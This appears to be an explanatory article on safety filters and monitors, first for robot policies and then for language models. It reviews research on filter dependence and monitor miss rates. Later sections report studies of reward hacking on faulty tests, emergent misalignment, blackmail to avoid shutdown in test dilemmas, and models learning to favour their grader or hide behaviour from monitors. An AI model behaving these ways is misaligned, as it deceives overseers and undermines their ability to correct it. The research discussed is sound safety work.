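The left side is the best return a learner can achieve with the filter, and the right side is the best return a safe policy can achieve. They are equal because, in every state, the filter executes only safe actions and lets every safe action through unchanged.

If the filter stays in place, the policy does not need to propose safe actions. Because of action aliasing, an unsafe proposal can earn as much reward as a safe one, so a policy can depend completely on its filter and still be optimal.

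The corridor filter from the first section fails the requirement to leave safe actions alone. At 50 cm from the wall, it allows only 0.3 metres per second, although the vehicle could safely approach at 0.6 for half a second and stop on the 20 cm line. A policy behind such a filter can perform only as well as the stricter rule permits.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside the wall. They could not build an exact filter for a system with at least 40 sensor readings, so they trained two approximate ones. The first used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action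 only if the car could stop within 100 steps.

With the second filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. The first filter let some violations through, but there were fewer than with either of two comparison methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, returns matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. The car was simulated, so the second filter's predictions were not tested against real physics.

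### Policies that learn to work with the filter

Policies trained behind a filter can also learn tactics that suit the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained the policies behind a learned filter without penalizing its corrections, and they say the policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

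They compared these policies with others trained without a filter, and gave some of those the same filter for the matches. The table shows two of the four comparison methods. "Early ending" stops a training episode at any violation, and "adaptive penalty" adjusts the penalty for violations during training. In the second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training | Wins, equal roles | Games without a violation, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation, attack and defence |
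|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early ending | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early ending, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter late usually made the robots safer, but in the attack-and-defence game it lowered the win rate for three of the four methods. Wu and colleagues blame the filter's frequent interruptions, the chattering described earlier.

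Adding a filter after training can reduce performance even more for robot arms that copy human demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested such arms on three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table. Without a filter, the arms completed 91 percent of attempts but had no protection against collisions. With a filter that steered them around the object, they completed 4 percent, because the detours led to positions that the demonstrations did not cover. With a filter that only slowed or stopped them along their intended path, they completed about 70 percent.

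Training with the filter does not always work better, though. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes by copying an expert controller. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when it was trained with the filter and in 60 when the filter was added after training. With 20,000 examples, it reached its goal in 90 flights when it was trained with the filter and in 102 when the filter was added afterwards.

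These results support keeping a filter on once a policy has trained with it. But the learned filter, unlike the one in the theorem, was not perfect. With it running, the robots in the game still broke a rule in about one match in ten. Against a human opponent, the real robot broke a rule in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender.

### What a perfect filter would have to know

Zhang, Singh and colleagues say that the learned filter in *FAITH* only approximates the perfect one and that their theorem does not cover the controller they deploy. Their simulated humanoid stayed out of a protected area in 99.95 percent of 4,096 walks, or all but about two. When it was pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.45 percent of walks, though some pushes may have left it no safe option.

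A filter can fail because its model of the world is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied filters that predict danger with a world model, a neural network trained to forecast what a robot's camera will show next. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing filters underestimated how far the car would travel, intervened too late, and let it collide. One was designed to become cautious when several copies of the model made different predictions, but the copies made similar wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each forecast with what the camera then shows and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. It prevented a collision in the same test.

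Missing data can be as harmful as changed conditions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model trained without examples of a robot entering a certain failure region. It predicted that the robot would jump from that region to a safe place. One remedy is to treat actions as unsafe when the model's predictions about them are uncertain. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, and their method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than earlier methods. But until such a filter has enough data, it blocks many safe actions, so the theorem's guarantee of the best performance no longer holds.

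Sensors can limit a filter even when its model is correct. Filters that work from camera images first compress them into a short numerical description. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can end up with the same description. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either blocks a harmless action or passes a dangerous one. Bad readings also cause problems in simpler systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 to software that mishandled false spikes in sensor data. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has independent backups.

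Information can also arrive too late. The real humanoid in the *FAITH* demonstrations received ten laser scans a second but fifty commands, so it acted on the same scan for up to a tenth of a second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 cm in that time. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of such delays. Römer and colleagues allow for delay, measurement error and the speed of moving objects in their guarantee, but only up to limits fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover a person who moves faster than the limit. A slow policy is less of a problem than a slow filter. When Findeisen and colleagues made their drone repeat its first proposed action for another second, it hit walls in more than half of its unfiltered flights. It hit none with the filter, which checked the outdated proposal against fresh measurements.

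Finally, a filter protects only against the hazards its rule covers. The humanoid's filter keeps the robot out of one marked area but does not count a fall as unsafe. Under a hard push, the robot therefore gives up its balance and falls away from the area, possibly toward a second person whom nobody had marked.

### How often harm gets through

A simple calculation shows why dependence matters again once a filter is imperfect. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the filter misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe proposals, whatever the situation, and every miss causes harm. The share of harmful steps is

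$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{unsafe proposal}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{unsafe proposal}).$$

| Unsafe proposals | Harmful steps with the filter on | At 20 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2 in 10,000 | one every 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | one every 6 days |

Behind a perfect filter, these two policies would be equally safe. Behind this one, the first does harm 2,000 times as often.

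The second row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the filter is as reliable on this policy's mistakes as on any others. Suppose that 1 percent of steps take place in fog. The filter misses one unsafe proposal in ten in fog and none in clear air, so a test spread evenly over all conditions still gives a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The policy also errs only in fog, on one foggy step in 100, so its overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. The true rate of harm is

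$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001,$$

or 1 step in 100,000. Multiplying the two overall rates understates the harm by a factor of 100.

Software reliability researchers have known about this problem for decades. Littlewood and Rushby explain that if two separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, we cannot assume that they will fail together only once in a million. Some demands are hard for any program, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If a policy and a filter share a camera, that is an even more direct cause of joint failure.

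Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is allowed. It needs a backup so simple that engineers can hope to prove it free of faults. If $p_A$ is the chance that the complicated system fails on a given demand and $p_B$ is the chance that the backup contains any fault at all, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The bound assumes the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for $p_A$ and 1 percent for $p_B$, the chance that the backup is faulty, both fail together at most once in a million demands. A filter with a short, verified rule might have a $p_B$ that low. A learned filter that is known to make mistakes has a $p_B$ of 1, so the bound is no lower than it would be without the filter.

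### A monitor that became less effective as the driver improved

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured how a filter's misses depend on the policy it monitors. They paired the same emergency-braking monitor with five successive versions of a neural network learning to drive a simulated car. The monitor used a laser scanner, which the network did not. Each version drove 2,400 trips, with different amounts of traffic.

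In normal traffic, the second version would have crashed 0.5 times per kilometre without the monitor, which prevented 76 percent of those crashes. The fifth version would have crashed 0.29 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented 57 percent of those. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have stopped, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

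With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26 percent less than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more when both had it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic levels.

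Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. All five versions came from one training run, and even the best drove terribly. The network also trained without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on the monitor's alerts would strengthen the effect. There is reason to suspect it would, because a correction penalty discourages only the unsafe proposals that the filter catches. The policy gets no penalty for those the filter misses, unless the reward itself punishes the harm.

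That is not a reason to drop the penalty, since a policy that makes fewer mistakes of one kind and no more of any other is safer overall. But it means the filter's miss rate with one policy does not carry over to the next, so engineers have to test the policy and filter together again after every round of training.

### Little room for error at the boundary

Under the theorem, a policy has no incentive to keep its distance from danger, so if the highest return lies at the edge of the safe set, the best policy operates there. In one *FAITH* experiment, a simulated object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line, while the reward was highest 2 units away. The trained policy moved toward the limit and braked close to the last moment when it could still stop in time. It stayed safe every time, but the simulation had no unexpected dynamics.

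Two policies that both have a perfect record with an accurate sensor can perform differently when the sensor is slightly off. Suppose the corridor vehicle's sensor overstates its distance from the wall by 3 cm. A policy that relies on the filter to hold it at the 20 cm line will drive at 17 cm, inside the forbidden strip, for the whole trip. A policy that aims for 30 cm will drive at 27 cm and break no rule.

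Designers can move the filter's limit to 25 cm, which protects both vehicles from this error but also forbids some harmless actions. The extra margin helps only against errors smaller than the designers allowed for. A larger error puts the vehicle in the coverage gap, where the theorem does not apply because it covers only systems that start inside the safe set.

### What the intervention rate reveals

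While the filter is running, engineers can count how often it intervenes. A falling count during training is a good sign. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trained a planner for a drifting car, the filter changed the planned curves heavily at first and made fewer corrections as training went on. A high count can also warn of poor performance. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that frequent or large interventions can take a system far from its intended behaviour.

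The intervention rate is a poor measure of how much a policy depends on its filter. When Findeisen and colleagues trained a drone on their full dataset, the filter still corrected about two fifths of its proposed actions. They then bypassed the filter in 108 flights through narrow mazes. The drone never touched a wall, although it reached its goal in only 72 flights, compared with 96 when the filter was on. The filter's rule was stricter than necessary, so many of its corrections were not needed to prevent a collision. The policy depended on the filter more for reaching its goal than for safety, which the intervention rate could not have shown.

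A low rate can mislead in the other direction, because a single correction may have prevented a crash. Even a log of 10,000 steps with no corrections is weak evidence that the policy is safe without the filter. If steps were independent and the filter caught every unsafe proposal, the true rate of such proposals could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 20 an hour at 20 steps per second. Consecutive steps are usually alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

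The log also leaves out every unsafe proposal that the filter failed to recognise. It will therefore show few or no interventions whether the policy has stopped making mistakes or makes only mistakes that the filter misses. Engineers need information from outside the filter, such as a record of accidents and near misses, to tell these cases apart.

Simulation offers a better measure because an experimenter can run the same trip twice. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests that replay driving scenarios with and without a monitor to separate the interventions that prevented a failure from the needless ones. Terrosi and colleagues recorded each trip without the monitor until the car crashed, then replayed it and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed which crashes the monitor could prevent, but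 left out any that its false alarms might cause. Similar replays of a filtered policy would show how many of the filter's corrections were needed, without putting a real machine at risk. The results would be only as reliable as the simulator, which may have the same modeling errors as the filter.

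## Language models trained with filters and monitors in the loop

A language model acts by writing text, including commands for a computer to run. Developers first train it to predict text from many sources, then fine-tune it on example answers and use reinforcement learning to favour answers that score well. During fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they can add a filter to stop bad answers from taking effect, as engineers do with a robot's actions.

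A classifier used as a filter can replace a harmful answer with a harmless one, remove the harmful answer from the examples the model will imitate, or lower its reward. If the model is an agent in a test environment, the environment can act as the filter by blocking dangerous commands. These filters can all prevent the same harm during training, but they teach the model different things.

### A choice between two answers

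Suppose a model can answer a request in only two ways, and gives the unsafe answer with probability $p = 0.4$. Training adjusts that answer's log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise and fall with its probability. If the unsafe answer earns $R_u$ and the safe one $R_s$, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[p R_u + (1-p) R_s\big] = p(1-p)(R_u - R_s) = 0.24\,(R_u - R_s).$$

If a guard silently replaces the unsafe answer with the safe one, both answers earn the same reward and the slope is zero, which is another case of action aliasing. A penalty of 1 for the unsafe answer makes the slope −0.24.

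If the developers drop unsafe answers and train the model to imitate the rest, training maximizes $\ln(1-p)$, the log-probability of the safe answer. The slope is then $-p$, or −0.4.

| What happens to the unsafe answer | Push on its log-odds |
|---|---|
| A guard silently replaces it | 0 |
| It costs 1 point of reward | −0.24 |
| The classifier drops it, and the model imitates accepted answers | −0.4 |

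With a step size of 1, one update would lower the probability of the unsafe answer from 0.40 to 0.34 with the penalty and to 0.31 with imitation. The two methods differ much more when the model answers unsafely 99 percent of the time. The penalty's push shrinks to about −0.01 because the model rarely produces the safe alternative, while imitation pushes by −0.99 for each accepted answer. But only one answer in a hundred is accepted, so imitation needs far more sampling to collect its examples.

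Details of the training method can reverse these results. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If developers delete the unsafe answers before this comparison and the safe ones all earn the same reward, every reward equals the average and the push is zero. Silent replacement gives the full −0.4 if developers train the model to imitate the guard's substitute. Designers of robot filters face the same choice between recording the proposed action and recording the executed one.

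A guard that sometimes fails can make the unsafe answer more likely. Suppose it misses one unsafe answer in ten. A missed answer earns 2 points because it pleases the user, while a safe answer or a caught unsafe one earns 1. The unsafe answer then earns 1.1 on average, and the push toward it is +0.024.

Blocking a command only weakly discourages an agent from trying it if the agent can easily recover. Suppose an agent tries to delete a protected file, receives an error message, finds another way to finish the task and earns a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. The training signal against trying the deletion is only −0.012. Because the agent sees the error message, it may also learn to try the forbidden command first and change course only after seeing an error, but outside the test environment the deletion would go through.

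*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured real models and found that how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning gave some indication of how common it would be afterwards, but that its frequency could change dramatically during training. Predictions improved when they also included the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives. This advantage determines how fast the behaviour's log-odds change under GRPO, so a behaviour with no advantage should stay about as common as it was.

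### Filtered examples that pass on a trait

In the two-answer example, each answer is either safe or unsafe as a whole. Real answers also have features that a filter may not check, such as style and reasoning, and a model that imitates accepted answers learns these too.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* how a filter can fail even when it makes no mistakes. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that handled the faulty case separately. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without properly doing the task. When they also instructed the model to pass the tests even if that required handling the faulty case separately, it did so in 28 percent of its answers.

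The researchers then removed every hack. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, filtered the results with another language model and checked the examples by hand, which caught two or three hacks the filter had missed. This left 146 honest answers. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt or removing it.

Training made the model hack less when the instruction was left in, but on new problems of exactly the same kind without the instruction, the model hacked significantly more than it had before training.

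The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. In 32 percent of the examples the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20 percent it noticed that a test was wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the original model reasons about passing tests in 5 percent of its answers and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 2.5 percent. Training on the filtered examples raises the share of answers with this reasoning to 32 percent. It also makes the model more likely to follow the reasoning with honest code, so only a fifth of these answers are hacks. The hack rate still more than doubles, to 6.4 percent.

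If training continued until such reasoning almost never led to a hack, the hacking rate should fall again. Results from other models fit this account. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often and so had more to learn from the honest endings. For every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Azarbal and colleagues tested only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that this effect explains reward hacking in leading models today. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a good test of this account.

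A model can also pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. Filtering the data for mentions of cats would not prevent this, because the numbers contain none.

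Researchers still dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. That explanation is hard to check for Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results, which came from OpenAI models fine-tuned through a service that does not disclose its method. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can also pass on traits through the scores it gives. If so, a filter that is itself a language model could pass on traits through its verdicts.

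*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar result for a version of Google's commercial Gemini model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had not gone through reinforcement learning. Filtering out bad examples worked surprisingly poorly against three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers found small sets of prompts for which having a different teacher model write the answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the same prompts did not.

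This suggests that replacing a bad answer with a good one can teach a model something that deleting the bad answer cannot. Dropping a prompt leaves the model to generalize from the remaining examples, many of which came from the same teacher. But Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data carry the traits. Changing the teacher also had less effect on negative emotion.

Reinforcement learning can spread an unrewarded trait too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form,

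$$\Delta \bar{t} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, t)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $t$ is the trait and $w$ is reproductive success. In training, answers that earn more reward "reproduce" by becoming more likely. The researchers trained a very simple policy with GRPO, with a reward that depended only on an answer's quality. A trait that tended to occur in better answers became more common, and one that tended to occur in worse answers became rarer, though neither affected the reward.

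Reward could not strengthen or weaken a trait that no answer displayed. For a filter, this is a version of the coverage gap. If the training setup keeps a model from ever producing a certain kind of unsafe answer, training has no such answers to penalize, and the underlying tendency may remain.

### Traits supplied from outside

Researchers have also found ways to train a model on bad examples without passing on the bad trait. They supply the trait from outside the model during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to develop it, and then stop supplying it afterward.

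In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

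The method also worked on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become hostile or deceptive in general. Tan and colleagues tested three datasets that cause it, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment when the models were tested without it, though they still learned the narrow behaviour.

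Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In the two-answer case, imitating an answer that the model already gives with probability $q$ raises that answer's log-odds with a slope of $1-q$. If the model speaks Spanish 1 percent of the time by itself and 95 percent of the time when told to, the slope for a Spanish example is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as large.

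Other experiments support this explanation. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the insecure code gave no protection. After the researchers taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in four settings, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, the training prompts asked for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, and the model learned less of this behaviour than with ordinary prompts. Instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training reduced it more afterwards, as the arithmetic predicts.

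Preventative steering supplies the trait inside the model instead of in the prompt. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil". They took the average activity when the model displays a trait and subtracted the average when it does not. The resulting list of numbers is a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activity strengthens the trait.

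Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that subtracting the vector after training reversed unwanted changes but made the model less capable. The researchers therefore tried adding the vector while the model trained on harmful examples, then removing it. The model kept its good behaviour, with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction itself.

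This closely resembles the earlier guided-hand example, in which a machine removed most of the error and left the learner little to correct. The difference is that this method is designed to prevent the model from learning something, whereas the lack of learning was a drawback of guiding the hand.

### Whether supplied safety is also learned less

If a model learns less of a bad trait when something else supplies it, then by the same arithmetic it may learn less safety when a filter supplies the safety. Suppose a model answers safely 60 percent of the time by itself and 95 percent of the time with a safety instruction in its prompt. If developers train it on safe answers with the instruction in place, each example pushes the model toward safe answers with a slope of 0.05 (1 − 0.95) instead of 0.4 (1 − 0.6). Once they remove the instruction, the model may be little safer than before.

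The Spanish experiment shows that the effect does not depend on the trait being bad. An Anthropic result is more directly relevant to safety. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to be ruthless preceded the well-behaved answers. Good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it. An instruction that made good behaviour less surprising should therefore make the training less effective.

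There are good reasons not to extend this to every filter. An instruction or a steering vector changes the probabilities of the model's answers, while a guard that replaces finished answers leaves those probabilities alone. The guard may leave the model just as unsafe, but by hiding the difference in reward between safe and unsafe answers. A penalty for unsafe answers can restore that difference without any change to the guard, but it would do nothing about an instruction that had already made unsafe answers rare.

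The explanation based on surprise may also be incomplete. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can lead a model to show a learned trait, such as writing in capitals, only when that prompt is present. This may be why the Spanish instruction also somewhat weakened GPT-4.1's habit of writing in capitals, a result Tan and colleagues could not explain. Varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced the problem.

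Inoculated models seem to have learned more of the trait than they normally show. Tan and colleagues brought out misalignment with other instructions about writing code, none of which asked for malice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same with GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, which misbehaved under several prompts, including a benign one.

Such conditional learning would create its own safety problem, because a model might learn to answer safely when a safety instruction is present and continue as before when it is missing. A test that includes the instruction would not detect this filter dependence.

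Most of this evidence comes from imitation learning, but guards and penalties usually matter most in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues tested only imitation learning, though they cite a reinforcement learning study in which a related method reduced exploitation of flawed rewards.

### Taking the rules away before training

Supplied guidance can also help a model learn if developers use it to produce good examples, then delete it before training the model on them. The model then has to reproduce the guided answer without the guidance, and each example has its full effect on training.

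OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. A model first answered difficult requests with written safety rules in its prompt, reasoning about how the rules applied. A second model, which also had the rules, selected the best answers. The developers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model to produce both the reasoning and the answers. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using a judge that had access to the rules. The aim was for the model to recall the rules when needed, without having them in its prompt.

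Kutasov and colleagues provide more recent evidence with a comparison that separates filtering from guidance. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where, for example, an AI system can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

They first generated about 10,000 conversations in similar situations, kept only those in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, transparency and human oversight, filtered them in the same way, and trained the model on the remaining answers with the instruction removed.

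| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Filtered answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Filtered answers written with guidance | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The filtered answers in the second and third rows all end in the right choice, so the filter cannot explain the difference between those rows. The guided answers more often explained why the choice was right, while the unguided ones tended not to mention the chance to misbehave. Azarbal and colleagues used the same procedure with the opposite kind of instruction and got the opposite result. In both experiments, the model learned from the reasoning that the guidance had produced in the answers, which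 a filter that checked only the final choice could not control.

The last row is better evidence of internalized safety because its training examples did not resemble the test. In the examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the test the assistant faced the dilemma itself and could act. The result also depended on the quality of the training answers. The rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

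Training on scenarios like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The robot policies trained in small teams likewise generalized poorly to crowds. The model trained on advice did better on an earlier version of the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments. In a smaller model, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

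Some of the learned safety still depended on context. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The tests cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out harmful behaviour in others.

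These experiments are close to a filter-off test, since the researchers tested the model without the guidance. But the guidance shaped the training examples and was removed before training began, whereas a robot policy behind a safety filter trains with the filter on throughout and loses it only afterwards.

### What the reward selects for

A model penalized for unsafe answers may avoid them because it has learned that they are harmful or that the grader penalizes them. In either case, it earns the same reward and looks the same while the grader is in place. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide a behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up.

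In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model favor its grader over other authorities. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained each on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes. They then measured which of the two the model tried to please. In OpenAI's o3, later versions sided more with the grader.

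A model of this kind would depend on its filter in an unusual way, because its behavior would change according to whether it believes somebody is grading it. The result may not apply to all models, though, since vigji did not find the effect when repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Researchers are beginning to study when training favours one reason over another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier simplified model, *Physics of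 RL*, gave a similar result.

Suppose, for example, that a model trains in 100 environments, each with its own filter. A habit that satisfies one filter earns extra reward in only one environment, so only a hundredth of the training strengthens it. Working out what the grader rewards and doing that can earn reward in all 100, so training may favor this strategy over the filter-specific habits even if it starts out much rarer.

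General honesty or caution could spread in the same way if it were rewarded everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training generalized faster when they varied the environments, merely by adding more elaborate instructions and tools the model did not need. OpenAI researchers likewise found in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with other models. Variety therefore seems to help whichever general strategy the rewards favour, and a filter that a model can satisfy without behaving safely will favour the wrong one.

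### The missing filter-off test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model behind a guard that replaced its unsafe answers, then removed the guard and measured what the model had learned. The inoculation studies remove an instruction that encouraged bad behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues removed helpful guidance before training, so neither result can substitute for the docking or drone experiments.

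Researchers could easily design an experiment to test this by training several copies of one model on the same tasks. For the first copy, a guard would silently replace unsafe answers. For the second, the guard would also subtract a penalty from the reward. The third would learn to imitate the guard's substitutes. The fourth would train with the same task rewards but no guard, because reinforcement learning alone might change how often a model answers unsafely. If the two-answer example is a good guide, the copy with silent replacement should remain about as unsafe as it was at the start, unless the task rewards something that goes along with unsafe answers.

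The test would also need to include situations that the guard prevented during training. For a language model, the state includes everything it has written so far. A guard that stops an answer at its first harmful sentence keeps the model from training on what comes next, just as the corridor filter kept the vehicle away from the wall. Researchers could start the unguarded model partway through a harmful answer, or just after a dangerous command had succeeded, and see whether it stops or continues.

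## What remains when a language model's monitor or refusal layer is removed

Nobody has published that experiment, but developers do switch off some safeguards on language models, and later training can erode others. What remains depends on whether developers put a classifier around the model, trained the model itself to refuse, or left dangerous knowledge out of its training text.

| Safeguard | Did the model train in its presence? | What is left without it |
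|---|---|---|
| External classifier | Usually not | All the model's abilities, and any refusal it has learned |
| Learned refusal | Yes, training put it there | The same abilities, and often the recognition that a request is harmful |
| Omitted knowledge | The filter acted on the text before training | A model that lacks the knowledge but can use it if someone supplies it |

### A classifier around the model

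Anthropic offers the same model with and without some of its external safeguards. In June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model's classifiers are separate AI systems that screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

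Comparing the two versions is a kind of filter-off test, and it shows that the classifiers block access to the model's cyberattack skills without reducing them. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of these skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions reports that, with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in a simplified copy of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has identical weights but performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tests, because the classifiers consistently flag them and Opus 4.8 takes over.

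The public product therefore depends on its filter, as Anthropic acknowledges by crediting the safeguards for Fable 5's lack of unique offensive capabilities. But the model did not learn this dependence. The two versions share their weights, so lifting the safeguards leaves the model as it was after training. The same is true of a robot policy whose filter was added only after training.

Mythos 5.1 retains its learned refusal when the classifiers are off. It refused malicious requests about as often as recent Claude models when writing code or operating a computer, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Safety instructions in the prompt on Anthropic's website improved its answers, so some of the safety that users see there comes from the prompt.

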